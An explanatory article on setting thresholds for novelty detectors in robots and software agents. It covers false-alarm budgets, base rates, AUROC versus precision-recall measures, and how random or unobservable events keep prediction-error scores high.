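# False alarms and threshold setting for novelty detectors in agents

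## What a novelty alarm is and how it can be wrong

A novelty detector is a program that monitors the situations an automated agent encounters and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the conditions the agent was trained in or designed for. Engineers want these detectors in robots, vehicles and software agents because a learned controller usually gives no sign that conditions are unfamiliar and keeps issuing commands, which may be bad. An alarm lets the agent stop, hand the decision to a person, or switch to a simpler and safer controller. Researchers often use the terms "novelty detection", "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" interchangeably.

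A detector can raise an alarm when nothing it was meant to catch has happened, and it can fail to raise one when something has. Both errors matter more for an agent than for a one-off medical test, because an agent checks its situation repeatedly. Suppose a robot carries parcels along pavements from a depot to people's doors. If it works an eight-hour shift and checks its situation ten times a second, it makes 10 × 60 × 60 × 8 = 288,000 checks per shift, any of which could be wrong.

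### The agent and its reward

An agent is anything that picks one action after another in response to its surroundings. For the delivery robot, the *state* is its full circumstances at one moment, including where it is, how fast it is moving, what surface is under its wheels, and who is in the way. An *action* is a command, such as a speed and a steering angle. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action. Transitions can involve chance, since the same command on wet leaves does not always take the robot to the same place. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number that scores states by how much the designer likes them. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The states, actions, transitions and reward together form a Markov decision process.

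The person who writes an agent's reward has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths. She trains a classifier to recognise the terrain, then writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. The robot later comes to a pool of lava. The classifier has no category for lava, so it outputs a meaningless label. The resulting reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. Nothing in the reward signals a problem to the robot, because lava gets a value just as dirt does.

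"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer, Alice, wants, and as good evidence only for the conditions she considered. On a map with no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. Alice's choice between them therefore doesn't show what she wants the robot to do about lava, and the robot should treat both rewards as possible. In the simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots that planned for the worst of the plausible rewards drove into lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

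An agent should check for novelty before it acts on its reward mainly because the reward is much less trustworthy in situations its designer didn't think about. A detector is one way to notice those situations. But caution can also make an agent miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

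Most detectors have the same form. At each step, the detector computes a *novelty score*, which should be higher the less the situation resembles normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, the *threshold*. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, fits eight quite different detectors into this form. Each takes a recording of states and actions and returns one score per step.

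One common way to get a score is to predict what will happen and measure the error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) first record an agent running in normal conditions. They train a model on part of the recording to predict the next state from the current state and action, then set the threshold based on how large the model's errors get on the rest. In use, the model predicts the next state, the agent acts, and the size of the error determines the score. If the delivery robot's model predicts ten centimetres of forward movement and the robot moves two, perhaps because a wheel has jammed, the score is high.

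Suppose the robot's makers test such a detector on a twenty-minute recording, or 12,000 steps, in which a wheel jams for the last 2,000. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel jammed | 1,600 (correct alarms) | 400 (missed alarms) | 2,000 |
| Normal driving | 100 (false alarms) | 9,900 (correctly no alarm) | 10,000 |

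The *true-positive rate* is the share of novel steps on which the detector alarms, here 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal steps on which it alarms, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common jammed wheels are. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, does depend on this. It is 94% in this test only because the wheel is jammed for a sixth of the recording, which is more than a real wheel should be.

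Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold might catch 95% of the jammed steps but alarm on 10% of the normal ones, while a higher threshold might catch half and alarm on one normal step in two thousand. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, or *AUROC*, summarizes the curve in a single number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that scores at random has 0.5.

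AUROC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it gives weight to parts of the curve where no operator would run a robot. It also depends on the fault as well as the detector, so a buyer needs more than one AUROC to judge a detector. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated landing game, with nine kinds of injected fault. The highest AUROC was 0.999 when the fault added random noise to the lander's sensor readings, but 0.636 when it stretched the lander's movements only on steps where the main engine fired.

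### One odd reading or a lasting change

Sun glare whites out the delivery robot's camera for a tenth of a second. On another day a wheel bearing seizes, and every command after that moves the robot less than it should. Both events can push the novelty score over the threshold, and they may look the same at the first alarm.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) defines novelty as a permanent change in what the agent observes or in how the world responds to its actions, which excludes one-off sensor errors. By that definition, an alarm triggered by the glare is false. The definition makes sense if an alarm leads to halting and retraining the agent, because one bad camera frame doesn't justify retraining. But a single strange event can be dangerous, so a detector meant to stop the robot in time has to react to some such events.

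A lasting change may not be detectable immediately or at every step. For example, a seized bearing makes no difference until the robot drives. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes NovGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose rules change partway through, at a time the agent doesn't know in advance. In one world, a yellow key opens the door at first, but later only a blue key works. The agent can't see this change, so it finds out by trying the yellow key.

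This makes errors harder to count. Mittag and colleagues label every step after a fault begins as anomalous. Their engine fault changes the lander's movement only when the main engine fires, but a low score on any other step still counts against the detector, which probably explains some of the 0.636. When a change is lasting, an operator may care more about the *detection delay*, the time from the change to the first alarm, than about the share of steps with an alarm.

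### Alarms about nothing

A novelty alarm can go off when the world has not changed. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) separate novelty in the world from novelty in what the agent observes. They use the term "faux novelty" for cases where the observation is novel, or the agent judges something to be novel, but the world is not. A transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a familiar, motionless scene could produce it. Randomness can too, since an event can be hard to predict without being new.

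*Aleatoric uncertainty* is unpredictability that comes from randomness in the world, so more data does not remove it. Even after a million encounters, the robot cannot predict which way a pigeon will hop. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's own lack of data or knowledge, and more data can remove it. For example, a week of driving on cobblestones would do so for a robot that has only driven on asphalt. A novelty detector should raise an alarm for the cobblestones but not for the pigeon, and scores based on prediction error alone do not reliably distinguish the two.

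The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is standard, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the usual introduction to it in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, but it has critics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given the two words too many meanings, and favors deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at stake. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues more narrowly that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data a deployed agent collects where it works, although a single sample from elsewhere would remove it. For example, a robot can drive the same streets for years without learning something that can only be observed elsewhere.

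### Alarms about harmless changes

Unwanted alarms can also come from *nuisance novelties*, which are real changes that make no difference to the agent's task or safety. For example, if the council paints a mural on a wall along the robot's route, the camera images no longer match anything in the training data and the score rises, even though the robot could drive past without trouble.

Boult and colleagues changed the physics in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their near-optimal controller chose each push by simulating its outcome. They measured *regret*, the loss from the controller's action minus the loss from the best available action. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length did not affect the controller's performance, even though it kept simulating with the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did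 hurt performance. A detector that scores prediction error could therefore correctly signal a change in gravity even though the controller still balances the pole as well as before.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. Boult and colleagues call a harmless change "managed", and use "nuisance" where regret measured in the world and regret measured from the agent's observations disagree. A repainted cart is their sort of nuisance if the agent's sensors cannot register colour and the examiners mark it down for not reporting the paint.)

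Whether an alarm at the mural is false depends on why the operator installed the detector. Suppose the detector raises 50 alarms in one shift, 30 caused by glare, 15 by the mural and 5 by a jammed wheel. If the operator wants to catch danger, 45 of the 50 are false and precision is 10%. If the operator wants to know about any real change in the robot or its route, so that engineers can update their maps and models, only the 30 glare alarms are false. Precision for the same alarms is then 40%, with no change to the detector or threshold.

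Researchers differ on which changes should raise an alarm, usually depending on their purpose. Haider and colleagues expect an alarm when a disturbance is severe, but not when it is so minor that the policy performs as if it were absent. In their tests with minor disturbances, the policy lost at most 1% of its reward, and one detector, a Gaussian one, had AUROCs between 0.23 and 0.48, no better than chance. By their standard this is not a failure, because the detector had nothing it needed to report. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of software agents that work through a computer's command line, counts a change as novelty only if it breaks an assumption behind a previously successful strategy while the task stays the same, which excludes the mural. By contrast, in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (2022), Boult, Windesheim and colleagues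 say their detector succeeded in part because it detected many nuisance novelties, which they define roughly as changes that leave the agent's performance within its normal range.

Researchers disagree about sensor noise in the same way. Haider and colleagues argue that it should not define the problem, because noise doesn't change how the world works. Mittag and colleagues include it among their nine faults, because an operator would want to know about a failing sensor. A change that helps the agent can also be worth an alarm. In another NovGrid world, lava that used to end the run becomes safe to walk on. An alarm there is valuable to someone who wants the agent to learn a shorter route, but not to someone who only wants to prevent accidents.

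An operator can decide the detector's purpose in advance but can't judge individual alarms until they occur. Boult and colleagues observe that nobody can know the risk of an unknown thing until it becomes known, and that regret is worked out after the event. When the delivery robot stops in front of the mural, the person who answers the alarm has to look at the wall before deciding that the stop was unnecessary.

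## Working out how many false alarms can be afforded

Dangers are much rarer on the street than in the twenty-minute test, so the delivery robot's precision there will be far below 94%. An operator can estimate it in advance from the detector's true-positive rate, its false-positive rate and the *base rate*, which is the fraction of checked steps where the dangerous novelty occurs.

### From error rates to precision

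Suppose the robot makes N checks and a share b of them are dangerous. Writing TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates, the detector raises N × b × TPR correct alarms and N × (1 − b) × FPR false ones. N cancels out of the precision, which is then:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given danger into the chance of danger given an alarm.

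Suppose one step in 100,000 is dangerous, and the detector raises an alarm on 95% of dangerous steps and 1% of normal ones. Among 100 million steps, 1,000 are dangerous, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also raises an alarm on 999,990 normal steps, so about one alarm in 1,050 is correct.

The alarm is still strong evidence of danger. It multiplies the odds of danger by TPR/FPR, which is 95 here, raising them from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 1,050. Catching every dangerous step would hardly help, since only one alarm in 1,001 would then be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead would make one alarm in 106 correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to equal b × TPR / (1 − b), where b is the probability of danger before the alarm. That is just under one in 100,000.

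A precision of one half is only a convenient target. Much lower precision is acceptable for a robot that can respond to an alarm by slowing down for a second, barely disrupting its work, than for one that phones a person every time.

### From steps to shifts

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low until someone multiplies it by the 288,000 checks in a shift.

| False-positive rate per step | False alarms per eight-hour shift | Average time between them |
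|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,400 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 2,880 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.9 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 3.5 in a million | 1 | 8 hours |

It is easier to start with an *alarm budget*, the number of false alarms per hour or per shift that the system and its operators can handle. The operator divides this budget by the number of checks in the same period to get the highest acceptable false-positive rate.

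Erbacher (2022) assumes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that a security analyst can work through 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, a person can answer 96 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so a single robot with a 1% false-positive rate would need 30 people. If one person looks after ten robots, each robot can raise at most 9.6 alarms a shift, so its false-positive rate can be at most 33 in a million. This limit is generous because it leaves the person no time for anything else.

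An operator can have enough time to review every alarm and still find that most of them are wrong. At 33 false alarms per million normal steps, with one dangerous check in 100,000, only about 22% of alarms are correct. If the operator also wants half of them to be correct, the limit drops to roughly one false alarm per 100,000 normal steps. The operator should work out the limit for review time and the limit for the share of correct alarms, then use the stricter one.

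### Counting events instead of steps

The figures so far count every step that raises an alarm as a separate alarm. But the robot sees almost the same street a tenth of a second later, so a score that is high at one step will probably be high at the next. If low sun dazzles the camera for four seconds, the detector may alarm 40 times in a row, while the person responding has only one problem to deal with.

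Correlation between steps does not change the average number of steps that raise a false alarm, which is still 2,880 a shift at a 1% rate. But if those steps come in bursts of 40, they cause only 72 interruptions, or nine an hour, which one person could just about answer. The interruptions may also cluster, for example with none all morning and thirty in the hour before sunset, so a budget also needs a limit for the worst hour.

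A simple way to count alarms is to start an event at the first alarmed step and end it once the detector has raised no alarm for, say, ten seconds. Mittag and colleagues use no waiting period, so each unbroken run of alarmed steps counts as one detection. One dazzle can then produce a dozen events if the score hovers around the threshold. But if the waiting period is long, a wheel that jams just after the dazzle is counted in the same event, which the operator may already have dismissed.

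Dangers also need to be counted as events, which can change the precision a lot. A base rate of one check in 100,000 could mean about three separate dangerous moments per shift, each lasting a tenth of a second. With 72 false events per shift, about one event in 27 is correct. The same base rate could also mean one 29-second wheel jam every 100 shifts. The detector raises 7,200 false events in that time, so only about one event in 7,200 is correct. Counted by checks, precision is one in 1,050 in both cases.

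### Axelsson's argument

The classic statement of the base-rate problem for detectors comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is two in 100,000. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records, two of them intrusive.

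A detector that catches both intrusions and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is still 58%. But at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the installation gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson had allowed for at most 100 false alarms a day, and he expected that at that rate nobody would care about the alarms. He concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

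He compared this requirement with published results and found that every anomaly detector in his main comparison had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for patterns of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement. This is discouraging for novelty detection, which has no known patterns to look for.

Better detectors have not solved the problem. Erbacher estimates that false-positive rates fell by a factor of ten at best in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson, while the volume of data grew by much more. For a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, with a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which was typical of recent detectors, he calculates that there would be about 443,000 false alarms an hour and that reading them would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation treats each packet as a separate check. Grouping packets would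 reduce the number of alarms, but it would have to reduce it by several orders of magnitude to make the workload manageable.

Another option is to accept the false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. The paper still recommends having analysts sift through the extra alerts, because a stricter detector might miss real attacks. This is reasonable when an unneeded alert takes up only an analyst's time and there are enough analysts, but less reasonable when each alarm makes a robot stop on a crossing.

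The response to an alarm can also change. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting helps if the danger develops slowly enough, but a robot about to roll off a kerb may not have time to wait.

Other researchers have built the base rate into the measure of performance. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes "intrusion detection capability", which is the information that the alarms carry about the intrusions, divided by the total uncertainty about the intrusions. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the delivery robot with 95% detection and one danger in 100,000, it is about 0.33 at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.83 at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The first figure is surprisingly high for a detector whose alarms are wrong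 1,049 times out of 1,050, because it reflects how much the detector narrows the search. That narrowing is useful, but almost every alarm the person answers is still false.

### What AUROC can hide

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and neither do the true-positive and false-positive rates used to compute it. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* counts this as an advantage, since a random detector scores 0.5 on every dataset. But if the limit on false alarms requires a false-positive rate below one in 100,000, only the leftmost hundred-thousandth of the ROC curve is usable, and that part contributes at most 0.00001 to the AUROC.

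One hypothetical detector catches nothing until its threshold is so low that 1% of normal steps raise alarms, and at that point it catches every dangerous step. Its AUROC is 0.99. A second detector scores 60% of dangerous steps higher than any normal step but can't tell the other 40% from normal steps. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it can catch that 60% without any false alarms, while the first raises 2,880 false alarms a shift before it catches anything.

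Real detectors with excellent AUROCs can also raise too many false alarms. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes an image detector with an AUROC of 99.11% on one set of unfamiliar pictures, but a false-positive rate of 4.71% at a threshold chosen using the test pictures themselves. At ten checks a second, that rate would produce about 13,600 false alarms a shift.

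A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall, another name for the true-positive rate, as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 cases. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 when there are 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 0.33 when there are 5 positives and 15 negatives. A detector that scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline on the robot's plot is one in 100,000.

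The curve predicts performance in deployment only if the test has a realistic base rate, and benchmarks usually don't. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one novel example for every five normal ones. A detector with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 95% in that test, but on the street only one alarm in 1,050 would be correct. Mittag and colleagues test on equal numbers of novel and normal steps, where the same detector would reach 99% precision. An operator should put the detection and false-positive rates from the test into the precision formula with a base rate for the street.

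Many researchers go further and claim that the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is simply the better summary when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found this claim in 424 publications, 167 of which cited nothing for it, and they argue that it is wrong. They set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn and average over the results:

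AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (FPR / share of all steps that alarm)

AUROC therefore counts all false positives equally. AUPRC divides by how often the detector alarms, so false positives count more at high thresholds, where alarms are few. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend AUROC when misses do more harm or when the relative harms are not yet known. A novelty detector fits neither case neatly, because a miss may be very harmful but the alarm budget still rules out low thresholds.

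The *partial area* handles this more directly. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) takes the area between two chosen false-positive rates and divides it by the width of that range, which gives the average true-positive rate within it. Between 0 and 1%, the two invented detectors have partial areas of 0 and about 0.6, which ranks them in the opposite order to their AUROCs. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) adds a minimum true-positive rate and gives no credit for the part of the curve below it. An operator who has already chosen a maximum false-positive rate can instead measure the share of dangers the detector catches at that rate.

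All these measures need a lot of data at the far left of the curve. In a recording with 10,000 normal steps, the smallest observable false-positive rate above zero is one in 10,000, or 29 false alarms a shift. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are also imprecise when samples are small and positives rare, and questions whether their advantages justify this imprecision.

### If nobody knows the base rate

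The obvious objection is that an operator can't know the base rate of something that has never happened. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective, and he had at least seen intrusions before. The number of false alarms per shift avoids the problem, because it depends almost entirely on normal driving. Precision does need a base rate, but an operator can try a wide range of them. With 95% detection, the results are:

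| Dangerous checks | Average frequency for one robot | Correct alarms at a 1% false-positive rate | Correct alarms at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 a shift | 1 in 12 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 a shift | 1 in 106 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 a shift | 1 in 1,050 | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 every 3.5 shifts | 1 in 10,500 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 35 shifts | 1 in 105,000 | 1% |

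At a 1% false-positive rate, most alarms are false in every row. For half of them to be correct, about one check in 96 would have to be dangerous, and nobody should deploy a robot with that much risk. We can therefore judge this detector without a good estimate of how often danger occurs. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the objection matters, because the same detector could be almost always right or almost always wrong depending on how often danger occurs.

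A safe record can help limit the estimated rate of dangerous events. If a robot has completed 100 shifts without one, and such events occur independently and at a steady rate, then that rate is below about three per 100 shifts with 95% confidence. At that rate, even if a detector raised only one false alarm per shift, at most about 3% of its alarms would be real. However, the record includes only dangers that somebody noticed, and it is weak evidence about the rate in a new city or a first winter.

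An upper limit on the base rate can also help with missed alarms. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) compare a clean dataset with an unlabelled one that contains some novel cases. If they know the share of novel cases, they can subtract the distribution of normal scores from the mixture, estimate how the novel cases score and set a threshold that catches, say, 95% of them. They prove that an upper limit on the share is enough for a guarantee on the detection rate, although the false-positive rate can then be very high.

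The data needed grows with the inverse square of the share of the mixture that is novel. With a 5% allowance for sampling error and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 315,000 examples in each dataset when a tenth of the mixture is novel, which is a little over one shift of the robot's checks. When one in 100,000 is novel, it requires about 35 trillion examples, or about 120 million shifts. The proof also assumes that examples are independent and that future novel cases resemble those already in the mixture. Successive steps are not independent, and an unprecedented event may not resemble earlier cases.

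## Why random events keep looking new to a detector

The false-positive rates so far were assumed. On an unpredictable stretch of street, a detector that scores prediction error can raise false alarms on more than half of normal steps, and more training data will not fix this.

### The part of the error that data cannot remove

Suppose a shop on the delivery robot's route has a loose awning that flaps in the wind. Each time the robot passes, its model predicts the height of the awning's edge, and the detector raises an alarm if the prediction is off by more than 3 centimetres. The height varies randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, so its variance (the standard deviation squared) is 25 square centimetres.

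Call the actual height y, its average m and the model's prediction p. The error has two parts:

y − p = (y − m) + (m − p)

Squaring this gives (y − m)² + (m − p)² + 2(y − m)(m − p). The last term averages to zero over many visits, because the deviations above and below the average height cancel out and the model can't tell which is coming. That leaves:

expected squared error = (m − p)² + variance of the outcome

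The first part is the model's own error, which shrinks as the model learns the average height. The second part comes from the wind and stays the same. If the heights follow a normal distribution, the detector behaves like this as the model improves:

| Distance between prediction and true average | Expected squared error | Visits with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 125 | 92% |
| 5 cm | 50 | 71% |
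| 2 cm | 29 | 58% |
| 0 cm (perfect model) | 25 | 55% |

Even with a perfect model, the detector will raise an alarm on about 55% of visits for as long as the awning flaps.

Raising the threshold to about 22 centimetres would limit the alarms to one visit in 100,000. But if the same threshold applies everywhere, the detector will also ignore a 20-centimetre error in the predicted distance to a brick wall, even though that error could mean that the brakes are failing.

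Random events can also keep looking new to models that predict probabilities. Their usual score is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that even a perfect model's average surprisal equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness.

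In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in a neural network without an agent. They trained the network to predict the second image in pairs of handwritten digits. If the first image was a 0, the second was identical, and if it was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. The network learned to predict the pairs starting with 0 but could not reduce its error on those starting with 1, which stayed much larger. They also note that an agent observes only the total error, so it can't tell from a high score how much comes from randomness and how much from what it hasn't yet learned.

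### From curiosity to the noisy television

Researchers first ran into this problem while trying to make agents curious. If a task's reward is rare, an agent that wanders at random may never find it. A designer can add a reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts badly, hoping that the agent has not yet explored them.

Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) proposed rewarding an agent for going to places its model predicts badly. As the model gets better at predicting a place, the reward for going there falls and the agent moves on, which is the "boredom" in the title. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) explained that in a partly random world, the agent would concentrate on the unpredictable parts because its model can't improve there. The paper proposed rewarding improvement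 in the predictions instead. With this change, the model's error in a partly random world with 100 states fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen of white noise, which is unpredictable but never interesting. Researchers now use the term *noisy-TV problem* for the way such random input keeps looking new to a detector.

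Pathak and colleagues revived prediction-error curiosity in 2017 with a method meant to ignore such noise. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations just before and after it. The features it learns should describe what the agent can affect and leave out the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. The agent then gets its reward for errors in predicting these *inverse dynamics features* rather than the raw image.

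Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They saw no noisy-TV effect in the games, so they built a test for it. They started with a 3D maze of nine rooms in which the agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

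Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two kinds of curious agent with and without the television, one using inverse dynamics features and the other using random features, which come from an untrained network. The television "drastically slows down learning" for both, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

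This result is milder than the irresistible attraction predicted in the thought experiment. The experiment is also small, since the study's learning curves generally average three runs. But it shows that inverse dynamics features do not protect an agent from being distracted by the television when the agent can change the channel. This is probably because a change of channel helps identify the action the agent has just taken, so the network learns to keep the television in its features.

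Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how strongly random events attract agents in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same picture, while in the other half every pixel is random on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5, so even a perfect model has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on a random cell. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error abandoned the predictable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. By the end, their models had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, about as bad as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, compared with 2.35 for agents that moved at random.

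A detector would also have trouble in this world, because a model that has never seen a particular picture might predict 0.5 for every pixel, which again gives an error of 7.07. An unfamiliar picture and pure noise then get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Scores that measure how rarely the agent has seen something can also fail. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both novelty (few past visits) and prediction error as prone to "noise-staring behaviour". A screen of white noise almost never shows the same image twice, so every frame looks like a first visit. Bhaskara and Wang tested a familiarity score called random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network and does so badly on unfamiliar inputs. The final error on the predictable half was 6.84 when the input was the picture and 2.22 when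 it was the agent's position on the grid.

### Noise that the agent sets off

Random noise may already be present in a place the agent visits, or the agent's own action may trigger it. Hou, An and Du (2025) call these state noise and action-triggered noise in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They tested both in a 3D maze with three rooms. For state noise, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. For action-triggered noise, the agent's view changed to a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Existing exploration methods covered less of the maze with either kind of noise, and action-triggered noise reduced their coverage more.

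Hou and colleagues also tested agents in MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. Agents with inverse dynamics features explored an average of 90.9% of the possible positions and speeds without the extra action, but only 12.8% with it, over five runs. Every other method, including ensembles, also explored less with the extra action. The drop was smallest for Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress.

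For the delivery robot, the awning is state noise. Triggered noise might come from its horn. When the robot sounds it, pedestrians jump left, jump right or stand still, and no model can predict which. An engineer who records a week of driving will have plenty of data on the awning, but very little on reactions to the horn if the robot rarely used it. If the robot sounds its horn whenever an alarm makes it stop, the pedestrians' reactions may set off the next alarm.

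Randomness can also affect how a command is executed. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of Atari games with added randomness, includes a setting where the game replaces 30% of the agent's commands with random ones. Wheels that slip on wet leaves have a similar effect. Such noise has no fixed location and can follow any command, so the robot can't avoid it.

### Surprise in a world that isn't random

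Burda and colleagues also name partial observability, a model too simple for its task, and poor learning as causes of permanent surprise. None of these requires randomness in the world.

*Partial observability* means that the agent's sensors do not show everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the robot pushes a garden gate that a resident bolts half the time, and its camera can't see the bolt. If the gate is unbolted, a push moves the robot 10 centimetres. If the gate is bolted, the robot doesn't move. A person who could see the bolt would predict the result perfectly. The robot's model minimises its average squared error by predicting 5 centimetres, so it is wrong by 5 centimetres every time. With the threshold at 3 centimetres, the detector raises an alarm on every push.

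Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance that such an agent faces into two parts:

variance given what the agent observes = average variance given the true state + variance of the average outcome across the states that look the same

At the gate, the first part is zero and the second is 25. At the awning, the values are reversed if knowing more about the street would not help predict the wind. The average squared error is 25 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. More driving with the same camera won't reduce the error at the gate, but a sensor for the bolt would, and a memory of finding the gate bolted five minutes ago might. Burda and colleagues similarly gave their networks the four most recent frames of each game, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

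It is less clear how much hidden information disturbs a modern world model, a network trained to predict how its surroundings will change. Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city blocks in 75% of frames of the game BankHeist and compared predictions that started from a clear view with predictions that started from a hidden one. In six test scenarios, starting from a hidden view raised the average surprisal of the model DreamerV3 by 1.15 and lowered that of the model STORM by 3.32. They conclude that DreamerV3 depends on a clear view, but the evidence is weak because its result varied by 2.46 either way.

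A model that is too simple also keeps making the same errors. The robot's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. If its model can only fit a straight line, the predictions will be wrong at some speeds however many stops the robot records. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the model's own error into two parts. *Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different datasets, and the rest depends on which data a particular model was trained on. More data reduces the second part, but the straight line's bias remains until the robot gets a better model.

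Poor learning can leave errors even when the model could represent the right answer, for example because training stopped too early. It can also leave a model ignorant of how random its world is. In another BankHeist test, the game occasionally teleported the player to a different city, with a probability of 0.001. Barsainyan and colleagues repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the results with the ordinary game. The true variance rose by about 300, while the variance that DreamerV3 and STORM predicted rose by less than 0.02. A detector that relied on either model's predicted variance would take a teleport for something new, even though teleports had been part of training. (If the probability applies to each step, 1,000 steps contain only about one teleport on average, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

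### Drawn to noise or stopped by it

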